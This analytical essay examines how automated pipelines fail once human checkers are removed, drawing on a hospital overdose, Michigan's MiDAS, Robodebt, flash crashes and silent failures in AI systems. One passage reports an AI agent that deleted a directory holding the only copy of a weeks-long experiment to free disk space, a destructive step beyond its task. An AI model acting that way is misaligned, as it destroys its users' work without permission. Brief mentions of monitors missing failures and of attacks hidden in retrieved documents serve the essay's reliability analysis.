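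The nurse who received them was working on an unfamiliar ward and had previously given this antibiotic only as a liquid or through a drip. She thought the dose seemed large. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. She scanned the first packet, and the computer confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the pills, and he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

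| Step | What the dose was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Normal limits for the drug | Warning, which the physician dismissed |
| Robot | The order | Match |
| Barcode scan | The order | Match |
| Nurse | Her sense of a normal dose | Doubt, which the scan overrode |

By the test of flawless copies, this was mainly an error that other components passed on, since an order in the right unit would have prevented it. The ordering system's part is less clear. If its designers meant it to keep the last unit used, the system and the physician both behaved reasonably, but the system applied a different unit to "160" than the physician intended.

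The barcode scan did more harm than having no scan would have. It was meant to confirm that the nurse gave the drug and the number of pills in the order, and it did. But it checked the pills against the same wrong order that the robot had used, so it could not reveal a mistake in the order. The nurse took it as a second opinion on the dose. She was the only person or system handling the order after the physician signed it that is known to have compared the dose with anything else, and she set that comparison aside because of the scan.

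She had other reasons to go ahead. The boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* describes a talk in which Wachter explained that staff at busy hospitals are under pressure to keep up, and that some fear questioning an order will make them look incompetent. In terms of the six functions, the nurse judged plausibility well but lacked context and did not feel able to stop.

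According to EyeWorld, Wachter suggested that a person counting out the pills in the robot's place might have noticed the mistake and raised a question. This is plausible, because a pharmacist knows how people usually take Septra, but the nurse in the phenytoin case collected 32 vials by hand and still carried on. Removing the pharmacist removed a chance to catch the overdose, though nobody can say how likely a pharmacist was to catch it. Wachter does not want to return to the old system, and in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) he says that patients are far safer with computers than without them.

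### How readily people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not warn them, from commission errors, in which they act on incorrect output from the machine, as the UCSF nurse did.

Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises a review of 74 studies from health care, aviation and research on human–computer interaction. When a clinical program gave wrong advice, the risk of a wrong decision rose by 26%. For example, if clinicians would otherwise be wrong in 20 cases out of 100, wrong advice would raise this to about 25. That average includes people who would have been wrong anyway. Research cited by Patient Safety Solutions counted only the cases in which clinicians gave up a correct decision because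 of wrong advice, which happened 6% to 11% of the time. Most people resisted the bad advice in most cases, but in a hospital that processes thousands of orders a day, even 6% would mean many lost checks.

Newer AI tools have not removed the problem. In a health care newsletter, Patel describes an experiment in which physicians trained to use AI could consult an AI system when they wished and reject its suggestions. Those who received wrong recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% in the control group, and were 18.3 points behind on choosing the most likely diagnosis. The results show only that this training was not enough. They don't establish Patel's conclusion that the cause is neurobiological and that training can't overcome it.

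The evidence is mixed on whether people supervise a machine better as they gain experience. PSQH cites research in which people relied less on technology as they became more experienced and more confident in their own decisions. But growing familiarity with the technology can lead them to doubt their instincts and accept wrong information. Automation bias affects both beginners and experts. The conflict may come from treating two kinds of experience as one. People learn what a normal result looks like by doing a task, whereas by using a reliable tool they learn that checking rarely finds an error. If Bainbridge is right about fading skills, someone who delegates the same task to an AI agent every day gains the second kind of experience and slowly loses the first.

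Lawmakers often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to take part. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty US government policies with this requirement. They do not object to human involvement but warn that adding a person carelessly can set up both the person and the machine to fail. They advise regulators to state which role the person should play and to regulate the person and machine together. A rule that merely required human approval would not have prevented the overdose at UCSF, where a physician signed the order and a nurse gave the pills.

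## How failures change when the human step is removed

Removing people from a pipeline can greatly increase its error rate even if every program stays the same. Suppose the automated steps give a wrong result with probability p, and people further along correct a share c of the wrong results. The final error rate is then p(1 − c). If p is 4% and c is 95%, the final error rate is 0.2%. Without the people, it rises to 4%, twenty times as high.

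Removing the people multiplies the error rate by 1 / (1 − c), whatever p is. The table keeps p at 4%.

| Share of errors that people catch | Final error rate with people | Increase when they leave |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2% | 20 times |
| 80% | 0.8% | 5 times |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2 times |
| 3.7% | 3.9% | 1.04 times |

The last row uses the share of prescribing errors that staff intercepted in the Mexican leukaemia study. Removing checkers like these would change almost nothing. A company takes the greatest risk when it removes its best checkers, and masking hides that risk. A manager looking only at final results would find 99.8% of them correct and could easily credit the software. To match that record without the checkers, the software would have to make one-twentieth as many errors as it does now.

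People also turn some right results into wrong ones. If they do this to a share h of the right results, the final error rate is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)h. When h is 1%, the rate in the first row is about 1.2%, so removing the people multiplies it by 3.4 rather than 20. When h is 4%, the error rate is slightly lower without them.

Companies often automate to handle more cases, which adds to the number of errors. With 20,000 cases a year, the people in the first row leave 40 wrong results, and without them there are 800. If the company then takes on ten times as many cases, it produces 8,000 wrong results, 200 times the original number. Keeping the same staff would not help much, because they could still check only 20,000 of the 200,000 cases, leaving 7,240 wrong results.

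### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency took people out of many of its fraud decisions in October 2013, when it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to Michigan Public (2015), MiDAS flagged cases in which the information from a person claiming benefits did not match the employer's, and soon afterwards issued a finding of fraud with nobody involved. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. In 2014 the agency recorded over 26,000 fraud cases, more than five times its yearly average.

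The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015 and reviewed the old ones. It started with cases the computer alone had decided and overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings (Associated Press, 2017). It then reviewed cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports 6,872 reversals among the first 14,454 of these. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final figures.

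| Cases | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first count | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer only, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, first count | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Some staff involvement, final count | 22,589 | 44% |

According to MIRS News Service (2017), the agency overturned 43,928 findings in all, or about 70% of those it reviewed, so the well-known figure of 93% is too high for the system as a whole. If the 40,195 computer-only cases include the first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only cases.

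In most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS could detect only that two records differed. The penalty step nevertheless treated each flagged discrepancy as a lie. A staff member could have checked for intent by asking the person what had happened.

Computer-only cases were reversed about twice as often as cases with staff involvement, a far smaller difference than the twentyfold one in the invented example. But the reversal rates do not directly measure how many errors the staff caught, because the review covered only people the agency had penalised and so left out anyone an investigator had cleared.

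Suppose that in both groups, 85 of every 100 people flagged had not committed fraud. If investigators cleared 73 of those 85 and nobody else, 27 findings would remain, 12 of them false, which matches the 44% in the table. The investigators would have caught 86% of the false accusations, and under the masking model, removing them would increase false findings sevenfold.

This estimate assumes that the two groups started out alike, which may well be wrong. The second group had contact with the agency, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so the first may include more people who had moved or never saw its letters. Investigators may also have received the cases that looked most serious. Either difference could explain some or all of the gap. A comparison with the years before MiDAS would be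 better evidence, but the review covered only October 2013 to August 2015.

Staff involvement did little to prevent one kind of error. In 72% of the reversals among the first 14,454 cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. If someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, averaging makes it look as if they earned $400 every week, including the nine weeks they were unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Investigators who accepted averaged wages as evidence would make the same mistake as the computer on the same cases, so their errors would be correlated.

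The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many were slow to do. Some of the people whose findings were reversed may therefore have worked while claiming benefits. If the agency had upheld all the findings based on averaging, its reversal rate for this batch would have been about 13%.

Missing records caused other errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press article, describes Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who truthfully reported quitting his job. MiDAS accused him of fraud, apparently because it did not have his report. The article suggests that the agency lost or corrupted some records while moving them from its old computer. Another man, Nathan Gazza, faxed the agency a form, but it went into a separate document system, and MiDAS could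 not read scanned documents.

Gazza's case looks like an interaction failure, since the document system stored the fax and MiDAS processed the data it could read. The lost records, however, were a component failure, so MiDAS is a mixed case. Better data alone would have prevented some of the harm.

The one remaining human check was an appeal to an administrative law judge. Judges were already blaming MiDAS for false findings by April 2014, but they could correct only the cases that reached them. Appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases from this period, compared with 62,784 in which people paid or owed a penalty without appealing. Even if the judges had made no mistakes, they could have corrected only about 7% of the total. They were also overloaded. FOX 17 (2016) reports that a state audit found the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

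Returning the decisions to people did not make the agency reliable. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they heard on appeal. Appeals presumably involve the most doubtful decisions, so the rate for all decisions would be lower, but 41% is still a poor record for a process run by trained staff.

### Robodebt

Australia automated a similar check on a larger scale, also using averages. The government's Robodebt scheme began with trials in 2015 and aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces a long extract from its report.

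The Department of Human Services had for years compared the income that people on benefits declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious discrepancies, about 20,000 a year. An officer read the file and contacted the person. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide exact payment details.

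Under Robodebt, the department sent people a notice asking them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or if they confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, describes the basic method as dividing a year's income by 26 to get a fortnightly income.

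This example uses invented amounts and a simplified benefit rule. A woman works for half the year, earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit. In the other half she has no work and correctly receives the full benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under the rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

| Amount per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
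|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $500 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | not claimed | $50 |

Her employer correctly reports $26,000 for the year, and $26,000 divided by 26 fortnights is $1,000. For someone who earns $1,000 in a fortnight, the rule correctly gives a benefit of $50. The system therefore calculates that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, which brings the total to $6,435.

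The tax data guaranteed a correct total for the year, but the benefit rule assumed a correct figure for each fortnight. Averaging the yearly total gives correct fortnightly figures only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits don't, since losing work is a common reason for claiming. Compliance officers had avoided this error by obtaining details of the actual payments. They treated a difference between two annual totals as a reason to investigate, but under Robodebt it was enough to raise a debt.

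Averaging was arguably a faulty component, because the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income and this step supplied an average instead. The Department of Social Services' own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes the result as neither accurate nor in line with the Social Security Act.

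Robodebt is therefore better evidence about the effects of removing people than about pure interaction failures. Officers had sometimes used the same faulty averaging method before, but in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement that the average matched their actual earnings.

The scheme also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when two versions of an employer's name did not match.

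### More cases, and weaker ones

In September 2016 the department went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, 52 times the old reviews' average of about 385 a week. ACS reports that 526,000 people received debt notices under the scheme.

In the masking model, the error rate p stays the same as the volume of cases grows, but here it probably rose. The department had identified 866,857 discrepancies over three financial years and would have reviewed only about 60,000 of them by hand. Because officers had picked the largest and most suspicious discrepancies, the commission thought the officers had probably already found most of the money. The remaining cases were more likely to have an innocent explanation.

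Robodebt shifted the work of checking to the people accused. Unlike the department, they knew when they had worked, but many could not prove it. The scheme went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would reply online.

In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact, so even if they had all corrected every error, the share of errors caught could hardly have exceeded 40%. By 27 January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

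The commission called the removal of human intervention "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted by ACS. This is convincing, but the important loss was the officers' investigation. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff relied on the tax data to raise a debt if nobody replied. Staff who follow that rule work more slowly than a computer but produce the same false debts.

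Slowness does limit the damage, however. At the old rate, officers would have needed a year to send as many wrong notices as the new system could send in a week. Newspapers were reporting many complaints by December 2016, about three months after the full launch. In that time, the old process would have handled about 5,000 cases, while the new one could send about 260,000 notices. The government nevertheless continued to raise debts from averages alone until November 2019, so most of the later harm happened because people who knew of the problem did not stop it.

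### A sale that took 20 minutes

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the report by two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Investors were already worried about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

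The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar or larger size, the company had combined manual orders with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

The two sales differed in more than human involvement. The earlier programs could respond to a falling price, and on 6 May the market was under unusual stress. A program with a price limit might have prevented much of the trouble even with no one watching. The comparison shows how quickly an automated sale can go ahead, but not how much of the difference came from removing people.

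High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. They seldom hold more than three or four thousand at a time, so they soon began selling too. Then they bought and sold contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

The sale program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, which created a feedback loop. If each contract it sold led to m contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would then sell another 0.09m contracts, so its loop gain would exceed 1 if m were above about 11. High volume usually suggests that a market can absorb a large sale, but it did not suggest that here, because fast traders who resell the same contracts can raise m without any new buyer entering the market.

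The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price stabilised and began to recover. Five seconds is hardly long enough for anyone to investigate a crash, so slowing a process can help even when people have no time to work out what is wrong.

People played a larger part in what happened next to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price change so that staff could work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges might cancel trades. Many firms withdrew from the market. Some traded by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

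With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., after people had checked their data and resumed trading. Each firm's pause was sensible on its own, but so many firms paused at once that the market had too few buyers.

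Based on the regulators' account, this failure came almost entirely from how the systems interacted. The sale program followed its volume rule, the fast traders kept their holdings small, and the other firms' systems stopped when prices moved too far. One could still fault the fund company for choosing a rule that ignored price.

Nanex, a market data company, disputes the regulators' account. It blames a flood of price quotes and delays in the data feeds, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012). Nanex also found that most of the program's sales came after prices had bottomed out. The regulators' figures partly support this, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. But that is still more than long-term investors' net sales of 30,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, so the program could have contributed heavily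 to the fall even though it made most of its sales later.

### Crashes faster than human reactions

Much smaller crashes can begin and end before a person can respond. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argues that markets behave differently at such speeds. The 2012 version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, describes 18,520 sudden price changes in US shares between 2006 and 2011. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds.

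The sizes of events that lasted more than a second followed a power law, which is common in financial markets and means that events become rarer by the same factor each time their size doubles. The sizes no longer fit this pattern when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. The researchers infer that people help to set prices at longer timescales, but that only machines do at shorter ones.

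One explanation for why markets behave differently without human traders is that fast programs have to be simple. In a model of this effect, each trader looks at the last k price movements and chooses among 2ᵏ⁺¹ basic strategies. If k is 3, there are only 16. When there are far more traders than strategies, large groups inevitably buy or sell together. The size of typical price swings is then proportional to the number of traders, N, whereas with diverse strategies it is proportional to the square root of N. A hundredfold increase in N therefore makes the swings 100 times as large when strategies are crowded, but only about 10 times as large when they are diverse. If this explanation is right, human traders protect a market partly by acting differently from one another.

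The model clearly explains how similar programs could produce large errors together, but the data do not identify who traded. Johnson and colleagues argue against blaming a market rule for crashes, because upward spikes were about as common as crashes. Their argument excludes a rule that affects only falling prices, but not one that works in both directions, such as the one Golub and colleagues propose.

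US rules protected the best price displayed on each exchange but not the next-best prices behind it. A trader could use an "intermarket sweep order", which takes the best-priced shares elsewhere and then trades through the remaining prices on a single exchange. The price there could move sharply even though other exchanges still offered better prices for plenty of shares. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, the last 57 of which were marked as sweep orders.

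Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 small crashes and spikes from four volatile months, attributing 68% of them to sweep orders and leaving about 28% unclassified. Their explanation does not rule out automation, because a program can also send a sweep order.

*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these events required rapid exchanges between programs. It found 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, one large order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. A person could have placed such an order, whereas only programs could have sent many small orders so quickly. The data recorded times only to the nearest second, which weakens the test.

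More precise data from later years point to a shortage of willing buyers and sellers. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) studied 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 100 in 2021, and found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices typically widened before an event began. When few orders are waiting, even a modest order can move the price a long way. Machines had taken over most trading by these later years, but the patterns were similar to those of 2007 and 2008, so the paper concludes that the mix of people and machines does not matter.

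This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, since the study could not observe which orders came from people. The number of events rose from 526 in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021, but 444 of the 2021 events involved American Airlines shares on a single day of frantic buying, so the figures are a poor guide to any long-term trend.

Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, find no evidence that high-frequency traders start these events but do find that they make them worse. The later studies weigh against the claim that interaction between fast programs causes most small crashes. But a crash that ends within 1.5 seconds is over before a person can do much about it, even if a person's order started it.

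### Rarer but larger losses

Replacing many people with one program can change the pattern of losses even if the average stays the same. For example, 1,000 benefit offices might each serve 100 people and have a 1% chance each year of misreading a new rule and treating everyone they serve wrongly. If the offices err independently, about ten do so in a typical year, harming about 1,000 people. A single program that serves all 100,000 people and has the same 1% chance of error would also harm 1,000 people a year on average, but it would harm all 100,000 in about one year out of 100 and nobody in the other years.

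Robodebt and MiDAS support the claim that failures become larger when the human step is removed. Robodebt's averaging rule produced false debts across Australia, and MiDAS produced tens of thousands of false fraud findings. They don't show that failures also become rarer, because both systems went wrong from the start. Nobody can tell from two notorious failures how many similar systems have run for years with fewer errors than the staff they replaced.

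*High-frequency trading during flash crashes* finds that, in financial markets, fast traders make it easier to buy and sell in normal times but stop doing so during a crash. Slower traders then step in, though they are not necessarily people. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, found that small crashes in UK shares happened more often than famous ones like the 2010 crash, so automated markets do not simply replace frequent small losses with rare large ones.

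The evidence for the other changes is better. Removing people who catch many errors must increase the number that get through, unless those people were introducing at least as many. The size of the increase in Michigan is uncertain because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Robodebt is strong evidence that automation can repeat one error on a huge scale, though the manual version shows that people with the same instructions can repeat it too. Both agencies also increased the number of cases several times over while reducing human involvement, so we cannot tell from their records how much each change contributed.

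The claim that failures spread faster without a human step has the strongest support, because it follows from how fast the system acts and doesn't depend on how well people check. Two of AWS's enactors left its main database without an address within moments, and a market can fall and recover before a trader can react.

Before a company removes its checkers, it can estimate what they contribute by recording every correction they make for a few months and auditing a sample of the results they pass. Australia could have done something similar with its trials and its manual scheme in 2015. According to the royal commission, the department launched the full online system without properly evaluating either.

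## Why these failures are hard to detect and trace

A company that has removed its checkers usually relies on monitors, programs that watch each component and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. A typical monitor measures whether the component is running, how quickly it responds, how often it reports an error and whether its output has the right format. These measurements are easy to collect and suit almost any program. But to monitor whether the output is right, someone who understands the component's purpose has to write a checker for it. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (2025) notes that good checkers take deep knowledge of the system and a lot of manual work.

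Monitoring each component separately, however thoroughly, cannot detect a strict interaction failure, because the failure breaks no component's contract. In the invented invoice pipeline that pays a supplier twice, all three programs are running, respond promptly and produce valid records. A monitor that tested each program against its full contract would find nothing wrong. Someone would have to compare the payments with the invoices to see the duplicate.

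AI agents make silent failures more likely. A conventional program often stops with an error where it fails, but an agent can carry on. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. In the software and computer tasks, 84.1% of the failed runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

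A test of the final result can also miss harm that lies outside what it tests. In one of these runs, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The project passed its test, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to describe the gap between what monitors report and what users experience. A system is in gray failure when at least one of its users observes a problem while the system's own monitor reports that it is healthy.

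| | Users see no problem | Users see a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports health** | The system works, or its faults are still too small to notice | Gray failure |
| **Monitor reports a fault** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Ordinary failure, which automatic recovery can start to fix |

In one example, a faulty driver cut a customer's virtual machine off from the network. Azure's monitor checked for a regular signal from the virtual machine, but the signal kept arriving because it went through a program on the same physical computer and never used the broken connection. The monitor recorded the machine as healthy even though the machine's own counters showed its network traffic collapsing, and recovery did not begin until the customer reported the problem.

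The driver in this example was a broken component, and Huang and colleagues were writing about component faults. But their definition depends only on who can see the problem, so it also fits interaction failures. They say gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, based on their experience at Azure rather than a count.

They also caution against relying on masking, because nobody replaces a faulty part if the rest of the system compensates for it without detecting it. Faulty parts accumulate until there are too many to compensate for, and the system goes down. Measuring exactly what users see would close the gap, but a cloud company can't do this for every customer, because customers use the same service in different ways. It can send test traffic that imitates them, though too much may overload a system already under strain.

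### What disappears with the operator

People who handle results leave evidence of errors without being asked. A clerk who corrects an amount leaves the old and new values in the file's history. An employee who is missing a figure emails the division that should have sent it, and someone who nearly approved a bad payment mentions it to a colleague. Managers can count the corrections, though many never do, and the email or the story may reach someone who can fix the cause.

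Software that replaces these people usually keeps more records than they did, since a program can log every step, but the log doesn't show which results are wrong. When someone corrects a result, the correction marks the error and records what that person thought the result should have been. A near miss reveals a weakness before it has hurt anyone. Reliability engineers use this kind of evidence in formal reporting systems, in which staff record each failure, find its cause and check that the repair worked. Staff can't do this for failures that nobody recognises.

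When nobody checks a pipeline's output, the first sign of trouble tends to come late, from the people harmed. Suppose a pipeline handles 200 cases a day and gets two (1%) wrong. Staff who noticed half of the errors would see one a day. If nobody checks and one in 20 of the people harmed complains, the first complaint arrives after ten days on average, when the pipeline has already harmed about 20 people. Whoever receives the complaint may settle it as a single mistake without looking for a pattern.

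Complaints are also an unrepresentative sample of the errors. A supplier who receives the same payment twice has little reason to report it. Others may not know that a decision was wrong, or may lack the time or evidence to contest it, as happened to many people accused through MiDAS and Robodebt.

Operators were never a perfect source of information either. An employee who quietly repairs the same fault for years hides it from everyone else, and it won't appear in a log of complaints or corrections. But she knows about it, and a colleague or an investigator can ask her.

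### A study of 150 incidents

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tried to measure how long failures go unnoticed in systems with several AI components. They collected 150 incident reports, 97 from public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies that ran such systems in 2024 and 2025. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or trigger an alert to the engineer on duty. Two researchers classified every incident by the handover where it started, how it spread and how it was detected.

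In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs that passed every health check. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these silent failures, about 500 times as long as the 12 minutes they took to detect crashes.

One of the companies had a system that answered questions from a collection of documents. It used a model to turn each document and each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and retrieved the documents whose embeddings were most similar to the question's. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, while questions still went through the old one. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the retriever still returned its usual number of documents. A language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days before a user complained.

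If the job's specification left the choice of embedding model open, no component broke its specification and this was an interaction failure. Many of the study's other incidents were not interaction failures. They include attacks hidden in retrieved documents and tools that changed their data format without warning. The 51% is therefore the share of all failures in these systems that were silent, and the share among pure interaction failures could be higher.

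Paul and Nandy also tested five remedies on a six-component system they built. They injected one fault for each of the 23 kinds of failure they had identified and ran each test 100 times with a remedy and 100 times without.

| Remedy | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Cuts off a component after five failures in 30 seconds and sends a fallback response | Failures reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 |
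| Quality gate | Tests outputs between components, such as how well retrieved documents match the question | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and request allowance | Failures affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% |
| Semantic validator | Checks whether an output makes sense for the task | Caught 81% of wrong outputs that had a valid format |
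| Typed interface | Enforces data types at every handover | 92% fewer failures from mismatched data |

A quality gate would probably have caught the mismatched embeddings within minutes. The gate in the experiment required an average similarity of at least 0.62, and the average in that incident was 0.41. However, the gates slowed a typical request by about 0.12 seconds.

These results are promising, but they come from a single test system, and the researchers chose both the faults and the remedies from their own catalogue. Faults outside it may be harder to catch. The 53 company incidents came from a small number of organisations, and outsiders can't check the anonymised reports. Most of the public incidents involved two popular software frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex.

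The comparison behind the headline result is also weak. With three or more remedies, average recovery time fell 71%, from 28.7 minutes to 8.4. But the system without remedies had only unstructured monitoring, whereas many real teams already use automatic retries with increasing delays, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge. If the real silent failures took days to detect, the test also can't measure how much time the remedies would save on them, because even the unprotected system recovered in about half an hour.

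### Crashes in one study and silence in another

The cloud study by Tang and colleagues seems to contradict the 51% figure, since 89 of its 120 interaction failures (74%) showed up as crashes or something similar. Reporting bias could explain some of the difference, because users are more likely to report a crash than a silent failure.

Suppose silent failures really made up 51% of the cloud failures too. Crashes would still make up 74% of the records if a silent failure were about a third as likely as a crash to be recorded, which is quite plausible. But this calculation treats all 31 failures that weren't crashes as silent. If some of them were merely slow or produced a visible warning, silent failures would have to be even less likely to be recorded.

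The systems also differ in that storage software often rejects a value it can't interpret, while language models seldom do, so one would expect more silent failures in AI pipelines even if users reported every failure. But conventional systems fail silently too. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) examines 109 such failures in nine widely used systems.

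Both studies miss the failures that nobody has found. The AI study's detection time of 4.2 days must therefore be too low as an average for all silent failures, because undetected failures have no detection time to include. Neither study can show how often failures happen, since a collection of incidents doesn't include the number of times the systems worked. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate failure rates.

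### Blame when no part is broken

After someone notices a failure, engineers still have to find its source. At Azure, a virtual machine runs in one group of computers and reaches its disk in another group over the network. If a network fault cuts off the disk, the virtual machine crashes, and the monitor for the first group may report a fault in the computers there. Huang and colleagues report that teams responsible for different parts blamed one another because nobody had clear evidence of the cause. In some cases, engineers found the cause by checking which equipment many disk failures had in common.

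In those cases, the fault at least had a location. In the invoice pipeline, changing either the first step or the third would have prevented the double payment. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. This definition, which is common in research on AI agents, would select the first step. It gives researchers a single answer to score, but only by adopting a convention that favours early steps. A company might do better to change the third step, which would also stop duplicates from other sources. The first step also met its contract, so strictly it made no mistake to correct.

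Experts disagree about which steps caused a failure even when they read the same log. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026), three specialists independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs by teams of agents. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The specialists' choices depended a lot on what each thought the agents should have done. A specialist who expects the team to search the web first will find fault with different steps than one who accepts writing code first.

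In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the failure built up gradually, and no single mistake decided the outcome.

### Disturbing the input

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) assigns blame to components statistically, across many runs. The method doesn't need correct answers to compare against. It runs a pipeline on an input and records every component's output, then changes the input in a way that should not affect the result and runs the pipeline again. A component counts as deviating if its two outputs break a rule that the tester has written for it.

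The researchers tested SETA on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects such as signals and speed signs, and passes some of them to specialised classifiers, one of which reads the speed limit. They added artificial fog, snow, blur and other disturbances to photographs taken from trains. Under their rules, the detector must not report new objects in the altered picture, and any object it still finds must have the same label and nearly the same position. Each classifier must give the same answer as before.

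SETA counts a run as a failure if any component deviates. Each component's score is

(failed runs in which the component deviates) / (all failed runs)

and dividing each score by the total of all the scores gives the component's share of the blame. Suppose that in 100 failed runs the detector deviates 80 times and a classifier 40 times, with both deviating in 20 runs. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so the detector gets two-thirds of the blame and the classifier one-third. But if the classifier went wrong in those 20 shared runs only because the detector had cropped the sign badly, repairing the detector would remove half of the classifier's deviations. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation and not cause.

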